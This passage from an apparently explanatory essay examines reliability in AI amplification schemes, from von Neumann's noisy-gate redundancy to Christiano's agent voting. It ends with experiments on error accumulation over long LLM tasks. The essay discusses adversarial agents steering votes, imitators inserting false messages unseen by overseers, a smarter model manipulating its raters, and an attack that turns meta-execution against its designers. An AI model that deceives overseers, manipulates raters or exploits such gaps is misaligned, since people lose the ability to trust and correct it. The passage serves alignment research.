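The restoring stage also has to shuffle the wires at random. Wires that branch off from the same gate are right or wrong together, so without shuffling, a gate may receive two copies of the same error, which then count as agreement. Von Neumann warned that this can make mistakes permanent in a machine with feedback.

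Von Neumann calculated that the NAND version works only if γ, the chance that a single gate malfunctions, is below 1.07%. With γ at 0.5%, an operation on bundles of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3% of the time, and with 10,000 wires it malfunctions less than once in a billion operations. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He judged this impractical for the technology of the day, though perhaps not for nerve cells.

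Someone eventually has to decode the bundle to read the result. Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, defends the assumption that this decoding is free of errors. He argues that it only interprets the result for an outside observer, and that the next computation can take the result in its encoded form. That is reasonable for intermediate results, but a user who wants one recommendation from an amplified policy needs someone or something to choose it, and that choice is again a last gate.

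### How much redundancy, and how much noise

Bundles require far fewer gates than repeated tripling. Gács reports that if a machine has m perfect gates, a version built from unreliable gates needs a number of gates proportional to m log m. Tan and colleagues credit von Neumann with the argument and Dobrushin and Ortyukov with the rigorous proof.

The logarithm appears because the failure rate of a bundle falls exponentially with its size. A machine with a thousand times as many operations needs each one to be a thousand times more reliable, which takes only a modest increase in bundle size. In the example with 2,500 tubes, making the bundles 25% larger makes each operation about 1,600 times more reliable. Repeated amplification uses nᵗ calls over t rounds, and the logarithm of nᵗ is t log n. Where the theorem applies, the redundancy per call therefore only has to grow in proportion to the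 number of rounds, even though the number of calls grows exponentially.

Some of this overhead is unavoidable. Reischuk and Schmeltz proved a lower bound of the same m log m form in *Reliable computation with noisy circuits and decision trees* (1991). Here m is now the function's critical number, the largest number of inputs that could each change the result on their own.

Later work also settled how much noise formulas can tolerate. Formulas are circuits where each gate passes its output to only one other gate, which makes them trees, like the tree of questions in amplification. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, credit Hajek and Weller's 1991 paper, *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, with proving that 1/6 is the exact threshold for three-input gates. Below that threshold, noisy formulas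 can compute every function reliably. At or above it they can't, whatever gates the designer chooses. Von Neumann had shown only that his own method fails at or above 1/6.

Evans and Schulman extended this to gates with any odd number k of inputs. The threshold is

½ − 2ᵏ⁻² / (k · C(k − 1, (k − 1)/2))

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. It is 16.7% for three inputs, 23.3% for five and about 44% for 101. The positive half of their proof relies on majority votes, and the negative half shows that no other gate protects a signal better.

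The noise threshold for two-input gates took longer to establish. Evans and Pippenger (1998) found a threshold of 8.856% for NAND gates in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, which has the same title as Hajek and Weller's earlier paper. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that no other choice of two-input gates has a higher threshold.

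A more general limit applies to circuits that reuse a gate's output. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, rederives it by tracking information. A gate with noise γ preserves at most a fraction (1 − 2γ)² of the information in its result about any one input of the circuit. A gate with k inputs can gather information along k paths, which makes up for the loss only if k(1 − 2γ)² is greater than 1. Reliable computation therefore requires γ to be below ½ − 1/(2√k), which is 21.1% for three inputs. Sun leaves open whether any designs work all the way up to this limit.

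In these proofs, "reliable" only means that the output is right with some fixed probability above one half, for every function and every input, so a formula that is right 51% of the time could qualify. The theorems show that accuracy need not fall to chance as depth grows. A user who wants failures to be rare still needs gates with error rates well below the threshold, and bundles or something like them at the output.

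Extra copies can also do harm if no stage restores the signal. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* gives an example.

This 2026 paper copies every unit of a network r times and adds no restoring stages. In its main example, where a unit can have 256 inputs, copying makes the network reliable if the noise is below 0.072%. If the noise is above 1/512, or about 0.2%, a unit that should respond when any of its 256 inputs is on fails with probability approaching 1 as r grows. More copies make the total number of false signals more predictable, and above 1/512 that total is large enough to trigger the unit.

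### What the proofs assume

All of these results require faults that are independent, or nearly so. Von Neumann assumed that each gate fails with the same probability whatever its inputs and history, and he called this unrealistic. Gács's construction allows some dependence, as long as the probability that all j errors in any given set occur is at most pʲ, where p bounds the probability of a single error. This condition still rules out a common cause that makes three copies fail together almost as often as one.

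A small fraction of shared errors is enough to cancel the benefit of voting. Suppose again that the weak policy fails 1% of the time, but that in a tenth of those cases all three copies fail together. The majority is then wrong 0.12% of the time, and ten voted decisions fail 1.2% of the time, which is worse than the weak policy. Voting cannot correct a shared error, so each decision is still a single point of failure for such errors. For small ε, voting improves on the weak policy only if fewer than about one in n errors are shared.

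The proofs also depend on the machine's layout being reliable. Gács points out that von Neumann had to assume that the intricate wiring of his circuits never fails. Gács's own design repairs its organisation as it runs, but the proof is very long. In amplification, the policy often decides which sub-questions to ask and where to send the answers, so a bad decision can change how the steps are connected as well as the answers passed between them.

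Voting also requires one right answer and a way to tell when two copies have given it. This is easy with on/off signals. But two good plans for the same project may share hardly a sentence, so a majority gate would have no matching answers to count. Deciding whether two long answers agree may itself take judgment, which would add another unreliable decision.

Having more than two possible answers can help, however. *Doeblin Curves* (2026) describes research on noisy circuits as mostly limited to binary operations, and derives limits for gates with more values. Tan and colleagues show that with q values and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, reliable computation is possible at any error rate below (q − 1)/q, provided the gates have enough inputs. With ten values, the right value could still be the most common one even if a signal were wrong nearly 90% of the time. This depends on the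 errors being scattered, whereas copies that share a misconception, or that sabotage the work in the same way, would all give the same wrong answer.

Reserving a third signal value for errors also raises the noise that two-input gates can tolerate from 8.856%, when every signal must be on or off, to 1/6 (about 16.7%). Santos's agents likewise coped much better with a timeout than with a false record in the correct format. Similarly, a policy that can reply "I don't know" helps the voter if it gives that reply when it would otherwise be wrong.

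Finally, a faulty gate can only put the wrong value on its wire, but a faulty copy of a policy that writes in ordinary language might also persuade the copies it is supposed to vote with to accept its error.

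## Reliability amplification: the proposed remedy and the objections to it

Christiano thought that reliability amplification, which combines several copies of a policy into one that fails less often, was necessary whenever distillation works by imitation. The alternative was to invent a form of capability amplification that loses no reliability, but he considered that strictly harder, so he split the problem in two. He also warned that if reliability amplification doesn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to the idea of composing a powerful aligned agent from weak ones.

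### Three agents and a vote

Christiano saw one natural way to do it, and wrote that if no variant of it worked, he wasn't sure what else to try. For a single decision, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw three agents from the weak policy's distribution.
2. Let them talk for a while.
3. Have each agent propose an action.
4. Let each agent vote for every proposal it approves of, whether that is one, two or all three.
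5. Pick at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Suppose each draw has a 1% chance of returning an adversarial agent. All three agents are good 97.03% of the time, and then any of their proposals is acceptable. Two or more are bad 0.03% of the time, and Christiano counts those cases as lost because the bad agents have a majority. Exactly one agent is bad in the remaining 2.94% of cases, and the scheme's value depends on what happens in them.

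Let q be the probability that the bad agent's proposal wins in a group with one bad agent. The failure probability after the vote is

3ε(1 − ε)²q + 3ε² − 2ε³

If the group gave up and picked a proposal at random, q would be 1/3 and the failure probability would stay at about ε. The vote has to do better than that, even though the bad agent has a vote too and can use it strategically by approving only its own proposal. Suppose it does so, while each good agent approves its own proposal and judges each of the other two correctly with some fixed probability:

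| Good agents judge correctly | Bad proposal wins (q) | Failure probability after the vote, from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 1.7% |
| 67% | 34% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 18% | 0.56% |
| 90% | 8% | 0.26% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.03% |

When the good agents are only guessing, the vote does worse than a random pick, because the bad proposal can get votes from two good agents while each good proposal can get an outside vote from only one. The vote does as well as a random pick when the good agents choose correctly about two thirds of the time.

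Christiano thought that any non-negligible advantage in recognising good agents or good actions would reduce the failure probability. A small change to the voting rule makes this true, at least for a policy that is fairly reliable to begin with. One of the three agents, chosen at random, acts as the judge and picks between the other two agents' proposals. If the judge is the bad agent, both proposals are good. If the judge is a good agent, which happens two times in three, it picks the bad proposal with some probability w. So q is 2w/3, which is 1/3 if the judge guesses at random and less if it does better.

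A slight advantage adds up slowly, though. If good judges are right 60% of the time, one round of judging lowers a failure probability of 1% to 0.81%. Christiano suggested repeating the procedure, with each group of three serving as a single agent in the next group. Getting just below 0.1% would take eleven repetitions and 177,147 agents per decision. With judges who are right 90% of the time, two repetitions and nine agents are enough to get below 0.05%. Distillation between repetitions would reduce the computation needed but could add new errors.

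Repetition lowers the failure probability only if that probability starts below (1 − 2w)/(2 − 2w), where w is the probability that a judge is wrong. This threshold is one in six for judges who are right 60% of the time and about 2% for judges who are right 51% of the time.

Christiano added the approval vote to his open-source code for ALBA, the training scheme he was developing at the time. The vote runs directly before the capability step. With this change, one item in the project's list of known problems went from "will fail" to "needs improvement".

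### Where the comparison with circuits breaks down

When a question has more than one good answer, a vote may not help, because the copies may all answer differently. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, and a policy that picks among the hundred at random, so it fails 1% of the time. Three copies of this policy will give three different answers 97% of the time. If the copies with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, any procedure for choosing among them will still return the bad answer 1% of the time, however many copies take part. The copies therefore need to be able to negotiate an answer that all those with good answers can accept, whereas a majority gate involves no negotiation.

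The scheme also assumes that the agents have roughly equal abilities. Suppose a draw returns a friendly human most of the time and a malicious superintelligence with probability ε. Christiano concedes that two humans deliberating with the superintelligence probably couldn't stop it. If it always gets its way, q is 1 and the vote nearly triples the failure probability, because three draws give three chances of including it. Even if its own proposal loses, it can get the group to choose whichever of the humans' proposals has a flaw that neither human can see. A bad agent of ordinary ability could try this too, but the good agents could counteract it by favouring the better of their two proposals.

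The discussion takes time as well. Tripling the number of gates in a circuit triples their cost, but each gate works as well as before. An agent with a day to make a decision has less time for the problem itself if it also has to criticise two other proposals and defend its own. Christiano wasn't sure that anything could make up for this loss.

### Long tasks need a shared plan

Most useful work takes a sequence of actions, and holding a new vote on each one may not help. Three agents writing a computer program together might each have a different design in mind. All three designs are good, and each agent proposes a sensible first step towards its own. Once the group picks one of these steps, it has in effect picked the agent that proposed it, because only that agent knows what should come next. If that agent fails later, the other two can't take over.

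The loss can be large. Suppose every agent has a 1% chance of failing at each step, and one failure ruins the program. With a perfect vote at each of a hundred steps, the program fails about 3% of the time. If the group depends on a single agent throughout, the program fails 63% of the time.

Christiano answers that the agents must share whatever they keep in mind. If one agent could form a private plan, the group must be able to form a consensus plan that serves the same purpose and that every member can follow. Then any of the others can continue when one fails. It would also be enough for two agents to share a plan, as long as the third could arbitrate if they later disagreed.

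This is a much stronger requirement than recognising a good proposal. A person may be able to tell that a colleague's design is sound without understanding it well enough to finish it. Writing the plan down helps, but some of what guides a skilled worker is hard to put into words, which may also be why tasks such as translation are hard to divide.

### Whether capability can stay ahead of failure

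Reliability amplification lowers the failure probability but also reduces capability somewhat, while capability amplification raises both. Suppose one reliability round divides the failure probability by R and lowers capability by Δ, and one capability round multiplies the failure probability by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. Whether alternating the rounds improves both reliability and capability depends on these four numbers.

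A developer who runs a capability rounds and b reliability rounds ends up with a more capable policy if aΔ′ is greater than bΔ, and with a more reliable one if a log R′ is less than b log R. Some choice of a and b satisfies both conditions exactly when

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability given up, and the right side is the capability lost in restoring that unit. Logarithms appear because changes in the failure probability multiply, whereas changes in capability add.

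For example, suppose that a capability round gains three points of ability and multiplies the probability of failure by ten, while a reliability round loses one point and divides that probability by four. One capability round followed by two reliability rounds gains one point overall and multiplies the failure probability by 10/16, so both ability and reliability improve. If a reliability round only halved the failure probability, undoing the tenfold increase would take four of them. Those four rounds would lose four points, one more than the capability round gained, and no other mix of rounds would improve both ability and reliability.

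Christiano called the condition quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing". He gave no estimates for the four numbers. The formula also treats capability as a single quantity that each round changes by the same amount, although he noted elsewhere that "more capable" is ambiguous.

The prospects are much better if the vote reduces ε to something of order ε². With perfect recognition, q is zero and the failure probability after a vote is about 3ε². Suppose regaining the ability lost in one vote takes two capability rounds, which together multiply the failure probability by 100. A full cycle then turns ε into about 300ε², which is an improvement whenever ε is below 1/300. A failure probability of 0.1% falls to 0.03%, 0.0027% and 0.00002% over three cycles, while one of 1% rises to 3% and then to more than 20%.

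In Christiano's argument for the squared case, the number of capability rounds needed to offset one vote doesn't depend on the failure probability ε, so those rounds multiply ε by a constant factor. Squaring ε outweighs any constant factor once ε is small enough. If a vote instead always divided ε by four, the same cycle would leave failure 25 times likelier, whether ε started at 1% or at one in a billion.

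But Christiano described the squared drop as the best case, in which two good agents always reach the right consensus. He expected something closer to a constant factor. The formula for the vote also gives a constant factor, because for small ε it comes to about 3qε, so R is about 1/(3q). Good agents who judge correctly 90% of the time get roughly a fourfold drop, and those who do so 99% of the time get about a fiftyfold drop. Only better judgment raises these figures, so making the weak policy fail less often doesn't help.

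### Failures that a vote can't remove

One reader objected that combining three identical agents doesn't help. Christiano agreed that the scheme relies on independent failures, and pointed to his definition, under which failure depends only on which agents one happens to draw.

Reliability amplification works in theory, but copies of one trained model share any flaw from its training. Training three models separately comes closer to producing three independent decisions, at three times the cost, though models that learn from the same data may still go wrong in the same way. How often the errors of real models coincide is an empirical question.

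Another reader noted that the scheme backfires on questions where the policy usually fails, which can happen even when its average failure rate is low. A policy might fail on 0.1% of its attempts at ordinary questions, but on 90% of its attempts at the one question in a hundred that is hard. With perfect recognition, voting almost eliminates failures on the ordinary questions but raises the failure rate on the hard ones to 97%. The overall rate falls only from 0.999% to 0.972%.

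Christiano doesn't claim that reliability amplification deals with such questions; he leaves them to security amplification. The reader then wondered what remained for reliability amplification to do, asking why the agents would fail if they only see inputs too small to corrupt them, and where a failure comes from if it has nothing to do with the input.

Imitation could plausibly produce the independent failures that the vote requires. Suppose the people who supply the training answers behave badly one time in a thousand, for reasons of mood or chance unrelated to the question. A perfect imitator would behave badly on a random one in a thousand of its own answers, and these failures would be independent of the question and of each other. A flaw from the training run itself might also be independent of the question, but every copy would share it. So the scheme probably works better against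 failures copied from people than against failures introduced by training.

The reader also asked whether the scheme would be unnecessary if developers could guarantee a model's worst-case behaviour. A guarantee against flaws introduced by training would prevent the second kind of failure, but it wouldn't obviously prevent the first, because an imitator that copies a person's occasional bad behaviour is doing what it was trained to do.

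### Security amplification

Security amplification aims to make it harder to find inputs on which a policy behaves badly. Christiano measures a policy's security by this difficulty and wants each round to multiply it. He prefers this measure to the share of inputs that are bad, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If finding a bad input is exponentially difficult, nobody will come across one in practice.

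He proposed a method called meta-execution, in which no copy of the policy looks at the whole input. Suppose an agent fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". One copy would read only the word "solitaire" and answer questions about it. Other copies would handle the other words, and another would work out how the pieces fit together without seeing any of them directly. The system could then act on the phrase although no copy had read it. An attacker would have to get the copies to write the phrase to each other themselves, and the copies could make that difficult by varying their wording at random.

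The phrase might still turn up by chance somewhere in a very large computation. Christiano hoped that reliability amplification could deal with these remaining cases, since they would be rare and random. Security amplification would thus turn failures that one input reliably causes into occasional failures that a vote can handle.

All this requires the smallest pieces to be safe. Christiano said he would feel fairly comfortable assuming that 100 million randomly chosen queries contained no attack on a careful person, but uncomfortable assuming it of 10³⁰. He didn't know where in between the attacks would start.

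In *Prize for probable problems*, he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Eric Langlois won $3,000 of it for an objection to security amplification. He argued that meta-execution is Turing complete, so a suitable set of copies can run any computer program. An attacker could therefore submit a harmful program as the input. Each copy would perform one harmless-looking step, while the system as a whole did what the attacker wanted. Langlois cited a precedent from computer security, where attackers take over a program by rearranging pieces of code it already contains. He credited William Saunders with the further point that when copies see less of the input, they are also less able to notice an attack.

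The objection doesn't prove that an attacker could steer any particular system this way, and Langlois acknowledged that the malicious inputs might be hard to find. Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution alone can't work, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

### Good parts and a bad whole

The Turing-complete attack is one example of how good agents can combine into a system that does harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky pressed this point in a critique that his research institute, MIRI, published with Christiano's replies.

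Yudkowsky starts from John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling symbols, and the room as a whole holds a conversation in Chinese. In his view, the room understands Chinese even though the person inside doesn't. The person also doesn't control what the room talks about, so if the room orders dinner, their taste in food makes no difference.

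Christiano had described to Yudkowsky a version of amplification in which people work for a single day, refer each other to colleagues by phone number, and never learn what the whole organisation is doing. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". Good people in such a system can apply their goodness only to what they understand. Even if they are free to break the rules, they can't tell when they should.

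Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that draws on advanced calculus. He asks how any number of agents could invent it if each knows only arithmetic in the morning, can learn algebra by evening, and then stops, unless they were blindly running a program that understood things they didn't. In that case, we could learn nothing about the program from the agents' goodness.

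Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but said his argument had never assumed they do. In his view, a system becomes harmful because something in it optimises for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no such optimisation, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. He thought the disagreement was about how far thinking can be broken into parts, and proposed settling it with experiments on simple tasks where the two sides expected different results.

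The reply clarifies what has to be true but doesn't show how to combine agents without adding harmful optimisation. Voting on individual decisions isn't enough to prevent such optimisation, which can arise even when ε is zero. Christiano thought that reliability and security amplification, applied to whole groups, could probably deal with harmful behaviour patterns that spread within a group. He didn't expect them to deal with harm that comes from asking innocuous questions in the wrong combination. Whoever divides up the task would have to know which combinations to avoid, which Christiano considered an important unsolved theoretical problem.

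Yudkowsky also questioned whether developers could detect a small ε in a system of this size. He imagines a bureaucracy that exchanges a quadrillion messages, where an untrustworthy imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of inserting a false message at each of a billion chosen points. About a thousand false messages would get through. A developer who compared the imitator with a real person at one of those points would learn almost nothing, because the two differ only one time in a million. He estimates that reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 against a single bad imitator would take about seven million comparisons, each requiring a person to think for a day.

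Christiano was criticising a different form of redundancy, in which developers train a million diverse imitators in the hope that at least one is honest, and use disagreements between them to expose the rest. He guessed that a clever method would need only a fixed number of comparisons for each bad imitator. But he had become pessimistic about large ensembles for other reasons, and now put more hope in verifying models and understanding their internals. He also thought that a final system even ten times slower than its competitors would be "almost totally doomed". The three-agent vote avoids that slowdown only if distillation makes the result fast again.

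The approach therefore depends heavily on distillation. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, which Yudkowsky found the most interesting feature of the approach. But an inexact imitation might be less trustworthy. He compares the problem to asking for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check that the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it doesn't also use the computer's memory chips to send phone signals. Likewise, even if an imitator passes every test people can devise, they learn little about the properties they can't detect.

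Christiano accepted that he couldn't count on perfect imitation. He planned instead to have a smarter, amplified overseer inspect the imitator's reasoning, and to find or rule out situations in which the imitator would behave badly. He considered both problems hard, and said a proof that either was impossible to solve would largely convince him he was "doomed".

### An exception under reinforcement learning

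Everything so far assumes that distillation works by imitation, which copies failures at the rate they occur. Christiano noted an exception for reinforcement learning, where the amplified policy acts as an overseer that rates actions, and the new model learns to choose actions with high average ratings. If the overseer fails 1% of the time, its failures change an action's average rating by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

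Suppose a good action deserves a rating of 0.9 and a disastrous one deserves 0, but the overseer fails 1% of the time. In the worst case, a failing overseer rates the good action 0 and the disastrous one 1. The average ratings are then 0.891 and 0.01, so a model that maximises its average rating will still choose the good action every time. A model that imitates the same overseer would do something bad 1% of the time. Averaging many ratings has much the same effect as a vote with many voters, so Christiano described this as a built-in form of reliability amplification.

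The protection weakens as the overseer gets worse. If the overseer fails with probability ε, the better of two actions is guaranteed to stay ahead only if its correct rating is higher by more than ε/(1 − ε), which is about 0.01 when ε is 1% and about 0.11 when ε is 10%. An overseer that fails more than half the time gives no protection, since two ratings can't differ by more than 1. If the failure rate stays well below half, a round of training can in principle remove the overseer's occasional failures, so they don't carry over into the next round.

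Christiano allowed for the imperfections of real training. A model that learns nearly the right behaviour may still make a bad decision one time in a thousand. Amplification then combines many of its decisions, so the failure probability grows as before.

Averaging also works only if the overseer's failures are spread at random across the actions. Suppose an overseer always gives full marks to one disastrous answer in a million. It looks almost flawless on randomly chosen answers, but a model that searches hard for high ratings may find the disastrous answer and then give it every time. Reinforcement learning therefore protects against random failures but makes predictable ones more dangerous. Christiano expected any system that aggressively optimises for a person's approval to reach cases where that person's judgment fails, and Yudkowsky expected a system much smarter than its raters to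 manipulate them by default.

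## Experiments on long chains of steps without correction

If a language model has the same chance of error at every step and nothing corrects its errors, each extra step lowers its success rate by the same factor. The first error should come after about the same number of steps, however long the task is. Since 2025, several groups have tested models on long tasks made of simple steps, with results that a program can check. Success often fell faster than it would at a constant error rate.

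### The Towers of Hanoi

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold disks along the way. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves but doesn't change the method.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. Claude, when it reasoned at length before answering, solved the five-disk puzzle (31 moves) almost every time. Models began to fail at around eight disks (255 moves), and beyond some size every model's success rate dropped to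 near zero. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported that models began to fail a little earlier, at five or six disks.

A constant error rate per move would produce a much gentler decline. If "almost every time" means a 95% success rate at five disks, the same error rate would give 66% at eight disks, 43% at nine and 18% at ten. Most models collapsed before nine.

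The position of the first error doesn't fit a constant error rate either. Claude's first wrong move came at around move 100 with ten disks, but before move 50 with twelve. In another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, Claude failed on a version with an 11-move solution, and it never got more than about four moves into that puzzle without an error. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models saw few worked examples of the larger river puzzles in training because the web contains few.

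The models also did no better when the instructions included the full solution method. This suggests that they were failing to carry out the method, and that finding it wasn't the main obstacle.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, disputed this interpretation. Lawsen, who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, made three main objections:

- Some models stop on purpose. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop there to keep the answer short.
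- The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people with the boat that Shojaee and colleagues specified, yet they counted those cases as failures.
- When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one.

The second objection seriously weakens the river results but doesn't apply to the Towers of Hanoi. The first may explain part of the collapse, especially since the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although they had room for more. A hard limit on length can't explain the collapse, because by Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens (word fragments) per move, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Deliberate stopping also doesn't explain wrong moves early in a list.

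The third objection shows that the models knew the method, though Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics. But the models wrote a short program instead of making 32,767 separate moves, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model errs when it has to make each move itself. Anyone who can write such a program should use it, but amplification is meant for tasks where nobody can write one.

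Meyerson and colleagues found that the constant-rate formula worked better when they called the model separately for each move and showed it only what it needed for that move. As the number of disks grew, the error rate per move then stayed about the same. This suggests that much of the extra failure in the earlier tests came from producing the whole solution in one long answer.

### A running sum

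In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without reasoning first.

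All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have a better than 50% chance of getting through 68. Sinha and colleagues also measured each update separately, ignoring whether the previous total was right, and found that accuracy fell as the task went on.

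They draw an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. If accuracy per step is constant and errors are never corrected, raising it from 99% to 99.9% lengthens the task that a model has a 50% chance of finishing from about 69 steps to about 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

They tested stronger models by asking for many additions in a single answer and finding the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. With reasoning allowed, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 additions, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If each addition had the same chance of error and any error spoiled the total, Claude's error rate would be about 0.05% per addition and GPT-5's about 0.01%, and this small difference would explain why GPT-5's list was five times as long. However, a sum can be computed in any order, so a model doesn't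 have to treat it as a chain.

For repeated amplification the gain is much smaller, because with ten calls per round a tenfold cut in errors buys only one more round.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy could have fallen over the course of the running sum because the model's input grew longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, of which a chosen fraction were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

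Both causes mattered. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself must have lowered accuracy. The more errors the researchers put into the history, the further accuracy fell. They call this self-conditioning and suggest it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text. After a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

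Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed a similar problem in 2010, in systems trained to imitate experts. Suppose a learner trained on an expert's behaviour makes a mistake at most a fraction ε of the time in situations the expert encounters. Its first mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, as when a car trained on careful drivers drifts onto the verge. It has no examples of what to do there, so in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong.

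Over T steps, a first mistake at step 1 leads to T mistakes in all, one at step 2 leads to T − 1, and so on. The expected number of mistakes is then at most

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

The bound on the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the chance of a mistake at each step. With 100 steps and an ε of 0.1%, the bound is about five mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later steps.

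The remedy is to let the learner act, have the expert show what the learner should have done in the situations it reached, and add those examples to its training. If the learner then errs at most a fraction ε of the time along its own path, it makes at most Tε mistakes on average. The squared growth is also avoidable if mistakes are easy to recover from. A learner that always gets back to familiar situations within u steps makes at most roughly uTε mistakes, which is again proportional to T if u is fixed.

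*LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of security risks in AI agents, applies the same reasoning to language models, whose early mistakes change the situations they face in later decisions.

None of this makes the first mistake more likely. Until it happens, the history contains no mistakes, so self-conditioning can't have begun and the learner is still in situations like the expert's. The chance of at least one mistake is therefore at most Tε, even in Ross and Bagnell's worst case. So self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B so rarely got through 15 turns without a mistake, and the squared growth doesn't increase the chance that naive amplification fails.

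The effect matters when a few errors don't ruin the result, or when later steps might correct them. In the earlier example, where steps introduce errors 1% of the time and correct them 10% of the time, about 9% of positions are wrong in the long run. If a history full of mistakes cut the chance of correction to 1%, half of the positions would be wrong.

Reasoning before each answer seems to remove self-conditioning. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate whether the earlier answers in their history were all wrong or all correct. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning trained these models to reach the right answer instead of continuing the text plausibly. This resembles the imitation-learning remedy, because the model learns from situations its own actions have led to. The second is that the models work out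 each turn afresh. Their reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers, and deleting earlier turns also helped models that don't reason. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully remove self-conditioning.

### Tests from 2026

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) split each step into parts and found that their error rates changed differently over a run. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, received 400 short records one at a time. For each record, it had to update a count of the records, add two numbers and flag any code that had appeared before. Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never miscounted. It got the code or the sum wrong about 0.4% of the time throughout. Its error rate in spotting repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second.

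That rise came from the task getting harder. Late in the run, the model was no worse at recognizing codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. But by then some codes repeated ones from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and the model more often mistook new codes for old ones, perhaps because there were more old codes to confuse them with. A single figure for accuracy per step would not have shown these differences.

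Serval also altered the history by adding ten to one count. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval put the true count in front of every later message, the model returned to it within two steps. In every step after the alteration, the model added one correctly. The error made every later count wrong but caused no new errors, so this is a different problem from self-conditioning.

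The reliable counting was also fragile. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model miscounted in every run.

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, on a harder chain. The model had to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 tool calls that each depend on earlier ones. In the basic version, ordinary programs did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. With one provider, 34 of 105 sessions produced an answer, and 21 of those were right.

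The success rate is therefore 62% excluding the sessions without an answer, or 20% including them. A constant error rate would then be about 0.25% per call in the first case and 0.8% in the second. Pai and Xian exclude the sessions without an answer because these include both development runs that someone broke off and runs in which the model looped or stopped early.

However, the failures weren't spread evenly. Nearly half of the sessions without an answer ended within the first 24 calls. At a constant failure rate of 0.8%, about 19 sessions would have ended by then. Over 30 did, though broken-off runs may account for some of the difference. Seven longer runs skipped the same eight of the procedure's 64 rounds, and none of the successful runs did.

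Success depended most on whether the model had access to its own earlier reasoning, and it dropped sharply without it. Moving the same text from the model's separate reasoning channel into its visible answers didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls.

The two tasks require different information from the history, which explains the apparent conflict with the finding that deleting history helps. A running sum requires only the latest total, so most of the history is unnecessary and the errors in it can only do harm. In the MD5 task, the model apparently used its earlier reasoning to keep its place.

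*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) also found that shortening the history made success fall faster as tasks got longer. The study covers nine models, mostly from 2024, on four kinds of task. A curve with a constant error rate fitted better than the two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But in a task that required following a chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight and 13% with sixteen. A constant error rate that gives 87% success at eight links would give 76% at sixteen.

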